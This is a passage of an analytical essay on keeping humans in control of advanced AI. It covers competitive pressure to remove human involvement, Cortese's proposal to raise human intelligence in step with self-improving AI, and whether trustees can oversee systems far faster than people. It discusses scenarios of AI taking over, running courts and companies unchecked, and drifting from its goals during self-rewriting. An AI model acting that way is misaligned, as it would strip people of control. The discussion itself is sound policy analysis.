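Equal access wouldn't remove competition either. *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* warns that augmented people would reintroduce it, and that in the long run it makes little difference whether unmodified humans compete with AI or with their own enhanced descendants. It argues that people can stay in control only if they prevent large populations of independent AI agents from multiplying and evolving.

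The last condition, that no rival gains by dropping human involvement, may be the hardest to meet, because its failure can cause the others to fail. How quickly that happens depends on how much human involvement slows growth. If a company that keeps people in charge grows by 20 per cent a year and an equally large rival without them grows by 21, the rival will be 18 per cent larger after 20 years. If the rival grows by 30 per cent, it will be five times as large. Customers' preferences or a modest tax could cancel the first advantage, but probably not the second.

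Davidson thinks the pressure would be manageable because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and honest AI could help them reach agreements. One of Kulveit's co-authors replies that even parties who want a deal can disagree about how to divide the benefits. A leader might also accept being rich and powerful for a hundred years and letting AI take over afterwards. Laws that slow AI could reduce the pressure within a country, but pressure from foreign rivals would remain unless the laws bound them too.

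### Cortese's parity proposal

Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, would avoid these difficulties by never letting AI get ahead. An AI that can improve itself would have to raise people to its own level before each further improvement:

1. The AI sets a target for its next level of intelligence.
2. It designs a test, rather like the Turing test, to compare people with that level.
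3. It finds a way to raise people's intelligence, using drugs, implants or other changes to the nervous system, until they pass.
4. It moves to the new level and starts again.

The AI would treat raising human intelligence as one more engineering problem to solve in improving itself. Everyone would become far more intelligent than people are now, but nobody would be superintelligent compared with anyone else. Cortese adds that many equal minds working independently would catch each other's mistakes, which a single superior mind couldn't do.

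The main obstacle, as Cortese concedes, is that an AI can change itself about as easily as a person edits a file, while someone who wants a better brain has to discover both what to change and how to change living tissue. People also have to change slowly enough to remain the same person, a limit that might not matter to an AI. If AIs could improve themselves every four months but raising people to each new level took ten years, a system that waited for people would complete one round of improvement while a rival that did not wait completed 30.

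Cortese proposes gradual uploading, which would make people as easy to modify as software. But nobody yet knows how to upload a person, and the AI couldn't be improved at all until someone did. Developers everywhere would also have to keep their AI level with people, because a single one who didn't could overtake everyone. Cortese considers an international treaty but admits that a developer who succeeded in breaking it might become too powerful to punish, so inspectors would have to find the project before it worked.

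Another weakness, which Cortese doesn't acknowledge, is that the AI would have to keep its commitment to raising people every time it rewrote its own code. Many researchers think it is very difficult to give an AI a fixed goal that survives such rewriting, and Cortese presents the plan as a way to avoid having to do so.

### Influence without parity

People often direct experts who know more than they do, which counts against treating control as roughly the same thing as intelligence, as Cortese does. A patient can refuse an operation without a medical degree, and voters can decide where to build a bridge without knowing how to design one. People keep this control because they can usually see whether the result is good, ask for a second opinion and dismiss an expert who fails them, and because the expert needs their money or votes.

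These supports are weaker with AI. The results may take years to appear, the second opinion may come from a copy of the same system, and the AI doesn't need a salary. It is also very fast. Aguirre argues that people can't meaningfully control systems that think far better and hundreds of times faster than they do, even if those systems are trying to do what people want. At 100 times human speed, a system would do more than eight years' work between monthly board meetings.

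Davidson thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could increase people's effective control, because the AI would be better at getting them what they want. He compares keeping people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison is apt, but it also shows a risk. A ten-year-old who inherits a company can safely leave it to trustees because other adults run the courts and will step in if the trustees steal from her. If AI ran both the company and the courts, she would have to rely entirely on its loyalty.

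Aguirre's argument is strongest against the idea that people could supervise such systems decision by decision. Trustees who set goals and limits in advance, and who can stop the system when it breaks them, could do so without keeping up with all of its reasoning, but they would have to be able to manage without it for a while. The hospital could keep enough doctors to run its emergency ward for a month, and switch the system off once a year to make sure they still can. That would cost money every year, and a rival hospital that skipped this precaution would look better run until its own system failed.
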